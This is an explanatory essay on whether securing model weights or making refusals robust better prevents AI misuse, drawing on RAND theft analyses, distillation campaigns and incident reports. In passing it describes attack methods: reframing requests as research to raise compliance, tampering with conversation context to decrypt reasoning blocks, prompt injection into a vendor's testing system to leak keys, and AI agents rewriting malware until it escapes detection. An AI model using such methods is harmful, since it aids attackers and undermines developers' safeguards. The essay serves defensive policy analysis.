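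The trial was too small to settle whether AI raised success rates. The researchers had planned for rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but both were far lower. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Still, the results suggest that models from mid-2025 didn't turn many novices into competent virologists.

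The trial may also understate the danger. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, a weakness that newer models may not share, and there appears to be no similar published trial with 2026 models. A terrorist group could also work for longer than eight weeks and recruit someone with training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from a model because they can recognise its mistakes and ask better questions.

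On the other hand, a real group would have to find its own laboratory and materials, which the trial provided. It would also have to combine the steps, some of which the researchers had simplified, into a working whole. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and model refusals don't restrict access to its videos. Greenblatt likewise expected physical trial and error to hold attackers back, along with a shortage of competent people who want to kill on that scale, but he said that many people who know more about the subject than he does are more worried.

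If AI helps novices only a little, there is less to gain from stopping them, whether with refusals or with weight security. Trained people may get much more out of either an ordinary account or a stolen model. States employ many of them, which favours weight security, but a small group with one good biologist could still use an ordinary account.

### What organised criminals could steal

A company needs good defences to stop even weak actors from stealing its model weights. RAND lists 38 ways to get at weights, and only eight are likely to be infeasible for OC3 attackers, the class that includes crime syndicates and terrorist groups, but feasible for the leading states. A capable criminal group might therefore manage as many as 30.

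Those ratings refer to the most capable attackers in the class and assume the victim is an average technology company with basic security. A method also counts as successful even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a thief might need several methods. Still, some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

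Criminals are therefore also a reason to secure weights, but standard defences may stop most of them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, covering 31 of the more feasible ways to steal weights. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. A company that did so would still be exposed to the most capable states, but most criminals and terrorists would find it much easier to jailbreak a model than to steal its weights.

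## The case that the main dangers bypass both safeguards

Weight security and refusals both matter less if dangerous people can get a model's help without defeating either one. Some already have permission to use the most capable models, and others can wait a few months and download an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

### Misuse by people in charge

Shlegeris worries about terrorists with new weapons, but he worries more about people who are already powerful using AI to gain far more power. His examples include the chief executive of an AI company who uses its models to become a dictator, and a head of government who uses AI to stage a coup from within and then to watch the population so closely that the regime becomes permanent. Shlegeris complains that people often talk about preventing misuse as if their work covered both dangers, when most of it only restricts customers.

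An AI company's chief executive can order his staff to give him the helpful-only version of a model, so he doesn't have to steal the weights or jailbreak it. A government can get the same access by taking over the company. Shlegeris quotes a commenter, jbash, who thinks the main risk is that such people will be "fully authorized to misuse" the weights, which no security measure can prevent. Alignment doesn't prevent it either, because if ordinary training reliably makes a model do what its developer intends, the model will also help a developer who intends a coup.

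Shlegeris wants more people to know what AI companies are doing, so that a tiny group can't seize power in secret. He also recommends tighter controls on insiders.

Another participant in the discussion replied that robust refusals also help against a rogue executive. The company's ordinary model would probably refuse to help plan a coup, so the executive would need a helpful-only model, which the company can put under special controls. Suppose staff send the ordinary model a million requests a day and the helpful-only model 500. A small team could read all 500 and require a second person's approval for the worrying ones, but doing the same for the million would make everyone's work much slower. The controls on the helpful-only model won't stop the executive if the ordinary model is easy to jailbreak, because the executive can use that one instead.

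This still depends on someone being able to say no to an executive. An executive could fire the people who guard the helpful-only model, or tell a loyal engineer to fine-tune the refusals away.

The same participant accepted that much abuse of power looks like ordinary government work, such as watching dissidents more closely, and that neither refusals nor insider controls do much to prevent it. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who submitted camera surveillance data on one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The company thinks the user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, but airport security staff might ask much the same question.

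The strongest weight security could even make government misuse easier. Ladish thought SL5 would need heavy government involvement, and Arnold wants security clearances for staff. A government that already vets the staff and guards the buildings would need few further steps to take control of the models. Under strict secrecy, fewer employees would also know what their company's models were doing, which is the opposite of what Shlegeris recommends.

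However, a government doesn't need SL5 to take over a company. One participant expects governments to take control of artificial general intelligence if they see it coming in time, because they have the force to do it and will see it as a national security matter. Leaving the weights poorly protected wouldn't stop them, and it would let foreign governments steal the model too. It would be better for outsiders to oversee how companies and governments use the models, which doesn't require access to the weights.

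Most of that work is political. Alignment researchers could contribute more directly to the controls on helpful-only models, but those controls require both robust refusals in the ordinary model and good security around the helpful-only one. Authorised misuse is therefore a reason to work on other things, but gives little reason to favour either weight security or refusals.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

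Attackers without special access can wait for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, which is less than Astral Codex Ten's figure of six months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyber tasks. Once an open-weight model has caught up, anyone with the hardware can download it, remove its refusals and run it unobserved.

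An average lag can hide a bigger gap on long, difficult tasks. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step cyber attack. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which take advantage of software flaws, so it probably fell short because it lacked skill rather than because it refused.

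For other kinds of misuse, open-weight models may already be good enough. Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight and four were closed. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. The organisation didn't use jailbreaks or follow-up questions, so a persistent user could probably have got more.

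Other people had removed the refusals from two of the open-weight models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. But intact safeguards were often easy to get around too. When the organisation changed the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

This was a pilot that covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and it graded text rather than what anyone could do with it. Still, if a model that people can already download gives a terrorist what he needs, neither weight security nor better refusals at Anthropic will stop him. These safeguards can prevent only misuse that requires a better model than today's open-weight ones.

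There are some obstacles to using the largest open-weight models this way. Removing refusals can make a model perform worse, and K3 is far too big for a home computer. But one group with enough servers could host a version without refusals in a country that tolerates this, and then anyone with an account could use it.

### What the lag means for theft and jailbreaks

Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed model m months after the closed model's release. A jailbreak of the closed model gives an attacker something extra only during those m months. Stolen weights can be useful for longer, because a thief may get them before the release. If the company uses the model internally for k months first, the longest useful lives are:

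jailbreak: m months

stolen weights: k + m months

With a lag of four months and two months of internal use, perfect refusals would prevent at most four months of extra misuse, and perfect weight security at most six. If a thief doesn't get the weights until three months after release, he gets one month of extra misuse. The difference between the two limits is larger for models like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release.

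Theft of model weights does less harm when open-weight models catch up quickly. A theft equals 26 two-week jailbreaks if the stolen model stays ahead of open-weight models for a year, but only 13 if they catch up after six months.

But the best closed models also keep improving, so the companies have a new lead to protect with each release. Perfect safeguards would always keep attackers about four months behind. How much that helps depends on what defenders do with the four months and whether the lag stays that short.

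### How distillation shortens the lag

One reason the lag is short may be distillation. The developer of an open-weight model sends a closed one many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce them. At each point in a saved answer, the student gives a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that the original model actually wrote, which means minimising:

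−Σ log p(next token in the saved answer | the text before it)

The sum covers all the tokens in the saved answers. If an answer includes the model's reasoning, the student can learn how to work through a problem as well as the result. Distillers therefore try hard to get the reasoning.

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of maliciously distilling American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The technology news site MeriTalk reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy, according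 to CyberScoop.

Anthropic published counts for five companies that month:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

That is about 190 million exchanges in total, according to Anthropic's own monitoring. Not every exchange became a new training example. Z.ai, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

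Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used fake accounts, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer by adding the same instruction to every request. At its peak, Alibaba collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

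Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the exchanges. The user with the camera surveillance data, for example, thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries.

### What distillation copies and what it misses

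Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the transcripts it trains on contain little about either. Anthropic's explanation is that the student learns to reason better in general. If so, a classifier that blocks only dangerous biology questions will not stop someone from distilling a model that is better at dangerous biology.

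However, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that the copies fall short of the full capabilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The copies also don't inherit the originals' safeguards, as Anthropic had warned in February.

Distillers need to query a model to copy it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. A distiller also needs a fairly capable model to start from and the computing power to train it. A terrorist group is unlikely to have either, but it can benefit if a company distils Claude and then publishes the weights of its own model, as Moonshot and Z.ai do. The group then only has to remove that model's refusals.

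### Defences against distillation

Kratsios said distillers also use jailbreaks to extract what they want, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Stopping distillers therefore depends partly on making refusals robust to jailbreaks, and Anthropic's defences against distillers resemble its defences against other misuse.

Some of these defences protect Claude's reasoning. Customers who build software on Claude receive its reasoning in encrypted blocks, which their software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt a block and print it by changing the earlier part of the conversation.

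Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how the company now prevents this. Its system checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to let Claude continue without the block. The check applies to all accounts on the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on Claude Fable 5.1 and several other models. On some models, Claude also ignores blocks from an unrelated account, which makes it harder for distillers to continue their transcripts after a ban.

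Anthropic has also trained two classifiers to recognise attempts to extract reasoning, and it looks for patterns that connect fake accounts. It sometimes bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. The company says it has turned down payment for trillions of tokens as a result.

In October 2026, Anthropic said distillers were getting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before. It said its anti-distillation system wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of legitimate use and was about as robust as its safeguards against helping to build biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. As KultureGeek points out, these are Anthropic's own measurements, and they don't show whether the distillers gave up or went to another company.

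Even a 99% cut might leave a determined distiller with enough. If it applied equally to Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day, the company would still collect:

3,000,000 × 0.01 = 30,000 exchanges a day

At that rate, Alibaba would need only eight hours to collect the 10,000 or so transcripts that Anthropic's definition of a successful attack requires. But it would have to sustain a very large operation, and the remaining transcripts might contain less useful reasoning.

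Academic research on defences against distillation has also had mixed results. In a comparison of nine set-ups, most defences that alter a model's answers did little against even a simple distiller. Withholding the model's reasoning worked best, but only for tasks that depend on reasoning. Other researchers had more success by rewriting the reasoning so that the answer stayed correct but a student model learned less from it.

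Distillers can also switch to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Z.ai's employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. This is good evidence that safeguards can work, but one company's improvements do little to lengthen the lag if its competitors don't make them too. The US government has promised to help, though Uren (2026) doubts in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that its plan will worry Chinese AI companies.

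It is unclear how much longer the lag would be without distillation, because the Chinese companies also do their own research. If stopping distillation lengthened the lag from four months to six, perfect refusals would protect each new model for 50% longer, and weight security would also become more valuable. This possibility favours work on classifiers and account checks, which mostly falls on the refusals side of the comparison.

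### Losing a lead through ideas

A competitor can also catch up by learning how a company trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach of RAND's weight security study to this kind of knowledge and lists 44 ways to steal it, in nine categories. Someone can pass on a valuable method in a short conversation or a few lines of code, or learn it by looking at a screen.

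Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels, each matched to one of RAND's five classes of attacker. Their main recommendation is to divide up knowledge so that few people know a complete method and each person knows only what their job requires. The lowest two levels mostly extend companies' existing security practices. The third adds formal classification and controls against insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, and some of the measures might take years and need government support.

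These restrictions would make research much harder, since researchers often make progress by sharing ideas. They would also have limited benefit if other companies soon found the same methods themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which insights are worth protecting.

A stolen method takes longer to use than stolen weights, because the thief still has to train a model. It is nearly worthless to a group without a data centre, but a state or a large company could use it to catch up. If the company then published its weights, weaker attackers would gain too. Vetting staff and dividing up networks protect both weights and ideas, so some work on weight security would also make it harder for others to catch up. Training a model to refuse would do little to protect the ideas behind it.

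### When a few months matter

A few months are most useful when defenders can spend them removing the danger. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, its developer can give it to the people who maintain that software first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Suppose they fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. By the time attackers get an equivalent model, the share they have fixed is:

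after 4 months: 1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48%

after 7 months: 1 − 0.85⁷ ≈ 68%

The 15% figure is an assumption, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. But in this case the safeguards do more than postpone attacks, because about half the flaws are gone by the time the attackers are ready.

Biological weapons are harder to defend against in four months. An attacker may also need a year or more to make one, so waiting four months for an open-weight model is only a modest setback. If the danger lasts for decades, that delay avoids only a small part of it.

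That small part could still be worth a lot. Suppose AI adds a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and that this continues until better defences arrive on a fixed date. Starting four months later would save, on average:

1% × (4 ÷ 12) × 1,000,000 ≈ 3,300 lives

The probability is invented, and Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices little help. The example only shows that a short delay can be worth a lot of work if the possible harm is large enough.

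A few months could also matter more if AI speeds up AI research. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) worries that Chinese developers will distil American models just as AI begins to accelerate its own development. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. A developer that gets such a model four months early could use it to build the next one sooner, and the advantage might grow instead of disappearing when an equivalent becomes public. Refusals are a weak defence here because much AI research looks like ordinary programming. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help build training environments and other internal systems.

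The lag could also become much longer than four months if developers of open-weight models stopped publishing their most capable ones, for commercial reasons or because a government told them to. Terrorists and most criminals would then have to wait until someone else published an equivalent, and refusals would keep dangerous help from them in the meantime. States could still try to steal the closed models or build their own.

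## Which routes attackers have used so far

Almost all publicly known misuse of closed models has come through accounts, either the attackers' own or ones they hijacked. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an outsider broke into a leading AI company and took its weights. This seems to favour work on refusals, but the difference is partly because misuse through accounts is more likely to become public. A developer can search its customers' requests and publish what it finds, whereas a state that has stolen weights has every reason to keep quiet.

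### Hackers with ordinary accounts

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It picked the most notable cases, so they aren't a sample of typical misuse. The hackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the company's general-purpose models, though Anthropic doesn't give the exact versions.

One group was spying for Russia, as far as Anthropic can tell. The company says its evidence fits public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. Its AI agents checked whether security software had begun to detect the group's malware, then rewrote the malware until the software no longer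 detected it. The group also used Claude to run commands inside victims' networks and to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it noticed the group. Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in a July report, which provides some outside confirmation. State-backed hackers apparently found an ordinary Claude account useful enough to risk letting an American company see their work, which complicates the idea that states steal weights while weaker attackers use accounts.

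Anthropic also banned accounts linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

In a third operation, a lone French-speaking hacktivist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Claude helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The hacktivist also built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

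Anthropic doesn't say how these hackers got past Claude's refusals, or whether they had to. Much of what they used Claude for, such as sorting data or fixing a program, looks harmless on its own, so better monitoring might have stopped more of this misuse than better refusals. Monitoring and refusals both count as work on the deployed model, but they need different research.

### Scientists, spies and a radio station

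The biological cases are harder to judge. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports on five cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which work done with its models might help someone develop a biological weapon. In one, from May, someone wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The work was on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and was to take place at a military research institute.

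The people involved in the five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Anthropic also said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 were well short of being able to help meaningfully with such work. So these cases are weak evidence of danger, and none closely resembles the terrorist group scenario used to argue for refusals.

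Anthropic has said more about how it detects propaganda. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led it to one Russian operation that ran its content through a radio station in the Central African Republic. Claude had refused the user's most aggressive request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and the user had switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal probably made the result less harmful, but it took outside investigators to get the account closed.

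A user may already have what he needs by the time he is banned. The Next Web reports that a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic thinks he was working with the country's intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local AI models, so banning his account did not stop it.

### Why attackers weren't using the strongest models

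Anthropic says only one of the misuse cases, a case of distillation, involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models. It says it found no malicious hacking activity on these models, and that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

This is encouraging, since attackers would presumably prefer a model that is better at hacking. But Anthropic had less than three months of public use of Fable 5 to examine, compared with nine months for its older models, and the public couldn't use Mythos. Opus may also have been good enough for what the attackers needed. And Anthropic can report only the misuse it found, which would leave out attackers careful enough to look like normal customers.

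For a month, the hacktivist ran the whole campaign on other people's API keys, the secret codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist spread requests across several keys, mixing them in with the owners' traffic.

### The market in stolen access

Stealing keys has become a business through *LLMjacking*, the use of someone else's access to AI models, usually to resell it. The security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and running AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz did not find enough evidence to blame one group for all the incidents.

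Wiz followed two stolen keys. Someone tested each key within 30 minutes of getting it. The thieves used one lightly for a few days, apparently to check that it still worked, then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The other turned up a week later in what looked like a reseller's pool and was used for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of them successful. At list prices, the two victims' bills came to over $100,000.

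Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a reseller called Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. Google's researchers think it can profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

A stolen key lets the buyer avoid identity checks and bans because the account belongs to someone else, but the model's refusals and the developer's classifiers still apply. Many people pay for this access, which suggests that a model is already useful to criminals with its safeguards on. They have little reason to attempt something as difficult as stealing weights when they can rent access for $60.

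### Reaching for restricted models

A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 broke into hotel booking systems before turning to AI companies in 2026. It planted malicious instructions in the system that one AI vendor used for automated testing. The system revealed the vendor's keys for several companies' models, and the group began using them for its attacks. The group then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

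The group wanted to use a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access, and Anthropic says they all failed. There is no sign that the group tried to copy the weights.

In April 2026, contractors working for companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, according to ai.rud.is. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, an early version that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of finding out, and says the contractors accessed no weights or customer data.

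According to Techzine, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. This may be the same incident, but neither account links the two.

The contractors' access could count as a failure of security or of safeguards on the deployed model, depending partly on how those terms are defined. Training Mythos Preview to refuse more requests would have limited what the contractors could do with it. Keeping them out would have required better control of keys and vendors, which is ordinary security work but does little to protect the weights file.

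### Two leaks and an insider

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. Some developers had lost control of their models' weights before then, but not through a break-in.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies stayed online. Meta had chosen to send the weights to many outsiders, so the leak does not show how easily someone could copy weights that never leave the developer's servers.

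The French company Mistral had a similar problem in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an older model, which Mistral had given to customers to run themselves. As with LLaMA, the person responsible didn't have to get through the developer's defences.

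Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, stole confidential material from the company, but not model weights. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models. He copied the text into a notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which hid where they came from. At the same time, he was building links with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

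Ding's method would not work for terabytes of weights, but his case shows that an insider at a well-defended company can copy valuable secrets for almost a year without anyone noticing. It is therefore reasonable to worry about staff with access to the weights.

### The Fireworks break-ins

A break-in in October 2026 did affect weights of some kind. Hackers twice got into the systems of Fireworks AI, which runs mostly open-weight models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers, that month. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that on 9 November the company said it had found an impact on "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for some accounts. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, takes "incomplete models" to mean incomplete model weights.

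This is the closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights by outsiders since the International AI Safety Report's cut-off date, but the evidence still falls short of confirming one. The word "impact" doesn't establish whether the hackers copied the weights, and an incomplete file may be useless. Nothing suggests that a leading closed model was affected. Fireworks also links the hackers to LLMjacking, so they were probably looking for keys when they came across the models.

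Fireworks first said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. It corrected this about a month later, after bringing in outside investigators. Another company with the same evidence might have left its first statement uncorrected.

### What goes undetected

These incidents became known in different ways, and in most of them the attacker did something that was hard to miss:

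| Incident | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| LLMjacking | Sudden heavy use and enormous bills |
| ShinyHunters' data thefts | Demands for money |
| LLaMA and Mistral leaks | Someone put the files online |
| Ding's copying at Google | Google learned in December 2023 that he was presenting himself as the head of a Chinese start-up |

An intelligence agency could steal a model without giving itself away in any of these ways. It would run the copy on its own computers, so the developer would get no unexpected bill, and it would not demand a ransom or publish the file. A state's agent would also try to avoid drawing attention as Ding did. Google found his uploads only because he was promoting his new company, about eight months after he had stopped making them.

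How much we should learn from the lack of confirmed thefts therefore depends on the thief. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that only 10% of such thefts would have become public by now. After finding no public theft, the chance should fall to:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

Now suppose the thief would be a criminal group, and that 80% of its thefts would have come out because it would try to extort the developer or sell copies:

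(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

These percentages are invented, but the difference between them is reasonable. The lack of confirmed thefts is fairly good evidence that criminals haven't stolen a leading model, and very weak evidence that states haven't.

Indirect evidence makes it less likely that the Russian hackers and Chinese companies that used Claude had a stolen copy of a comparable model. If Russia had stolen a model as good as Claude, its hackers could have used that instead of showing Anthropic their malware. Chinese companies would likewise have had less reason to collect some 190 million exchanges with Claude if they already had its weights. But an agency with a stolen model might not share it with other hackers or private companies, since every additional user could reveal the theft.

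An unknown amount of misuse through accounts also goes undetected. The publicly known cases are those a developer noticed and decided to publish, and a user who hides among a stolen key's legitimate traffic may never be noticed. The developer can still search its stored requests again when it learns what to look for, but it can't do this for requests sent to a stolen copy of the model.

### What each side should expect to see

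If people who prioritize securing model weights are right, there should be plenty of account misuse by hackers and little or no public evidence of weight theft, at least for some years. Thefts would come to light later through a defector, leaked intelligence files or a prosecution. They might also come to light if a foreign model gave a hidden response that a developer had built into its own model.

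If people who put refusals first are right, there should also be plenty of account misuse and little evidence of theft, because few thefts are happening. The difference would be that the account cases should become more serious as models improve, and eventually include a small group that got substantial help towards killing many people. When old intelligence files are released, they should show failed attempts to steal weights, or no attempts at all.

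The public evidence so far is consistent with both the case for refusals and the case for weight security. Attackers often misuse accounts, but the case for refusals rests on rare catastrophes, and a large number of data thefts is weak evidence of how likely those are. The case for weight security also rests on rare events, which are harder to detect.

A major attack that was clearly the work of AI, but that no developer could find in its logs, would settle the matter in favour of weight security only if the attack required more skill than open-weight models had at the time. Otherwise the attacker could have downloaded one.

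## How well AI companies protect their weights

A state that stole a leading model would probably keep quiet about it, so the lack of known thefts is poor evidence that the weights are safe. The companies' defences are better evidence. Companies design them mainly to stop criminals, and Anthropic admits that it can't reliably stop the most capable states. It is less clear whether the defences can stop every criminal group.

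### Thirty-eight ways to get at the weights

RAND based its 2024 list of attacks on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists. It included a method if there was good evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely. The 38 methods fall into nine categories:

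| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about |
| Stealing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Planting a back door in the login software |
| Avoiding the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes the system run harmful code |
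| Reaching hidden data or isolated networks | 3 | Picking up signals that the hardware gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code that the company builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

Stopping one kind of attack does little to stop the others. A company with excellent login security can still unknowingly hire a spy. In two of the AI-specific methods, model extraction and distillation, the attacker reconstructs or imitates the model by querying it and doesn't need the weights file.

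RAND then asked its experts to rate how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts revised the scores over several rounds, some held in workshops. Each score is a rough summary of their opinions about a single operation. They considered whether the victim was likely to have the weakness, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would think the attempt worth the cost and risk.

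The odds change a great deal between amateurs and leading states. Take RAND's estimates for exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, which were less than 20% for an amateur and more than 80% for the most capable states. But exploiting the flaw may only get the attacker closer to the weights. Suppose a theft takes three steps of this difficulty, and that the chances are exactly 20% and 80%:

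amateur: 0.2³ = 0.8%

leading state: 0.8³ ≈ 51%

The state is four times as likely to succeed at each step, which makes it 64 times as likely to complete the theft. The steps in a real attack would differ in difficulty, and these odds are for a victim with only basic security. Still, the example shows why adding independent layers of defence can stop weak attackers long before it stops strong ones.

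RAND's experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. They disagreed especially about attacks that use signals leaking from hardware, and about how easily a state can draw on many unknown software flaws. RAND thinks its estimates may be too low, partly because the most advanced attackers probably have methods the experts have never heard of. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

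A state that has spent years developing a way into a common program can also use it against an AI company at little extra cost. RAND cites reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and that North Korea spends roughly $400 million to $800 million a year on its own operations. A company that estimates how much it would cost to break in from scratch may therefore overestimate its security.

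### What the first three levels require

The lowest level, SL1, is mostly ordinary good practice. Employees need more than a password to log in, and the company limits who can access sensitive files. At SL2, the company also keeps the weights on servers, not laptops, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system, logs sensitive activity, and has outsiders test its security.

In its 2026 report on protecting research ideas, RAND said most leading developers might already be taking the measures the lower security levels require. But SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

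SL3 is based on the more pessimistic assumption that the attacker may already work for the company, have an unknown software flaw to exploit, or have studied the system for longer than its builders. The company therefore has to leave as little as possible to attack. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an attacker could try to exploit, including each program that can read the weights and each person who can log in.

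At this level, staff work with the model through software that makes its weights hard to copy. Sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. The company sets decoys to expose intruders. It also pays an elite outside team to attack it and gives that team access to its designs and code. It has to check its suppliers too, including those that provide its air conditioning.

RAND's 2024 measures were a rough guide, and RAND said they weren't a complete standard. Its August 2026 SL3 report is much more specific. It lists 262 controls, which RAND adapted from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Many security teams already know that catalogue, which should make the controls easier to adopt and audit.

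RAND allows six to 12 months for putting the new controls in place, so a company that started when the report came out on 25 August 2026 would finish between late February and late August 2027. A company that still fell short in December 2026 had therefore not necessarily ignored the controls, although RAND had published the main ideas more than two years earlier.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

SL4 is meant to withstand most ordinary operations by leading spy agencies. The company has to isolate its weight storage and use special hardware for every connection to the outside. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave, so an attacker who takes over the software can't simply remove the limit. Guards keep phones and other devices away from the machines. Some sensitive operations have a built-in delay so people can review them.

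Suppliers also face much stricter checks at SL4. RAND wants someone to audit the source code in all the hardware on the company's devices and confirm it is secure. An AI company can't do this alone, because it buys most of its equipment from other companies, which would have to give access to their code. Where it is available, SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it.

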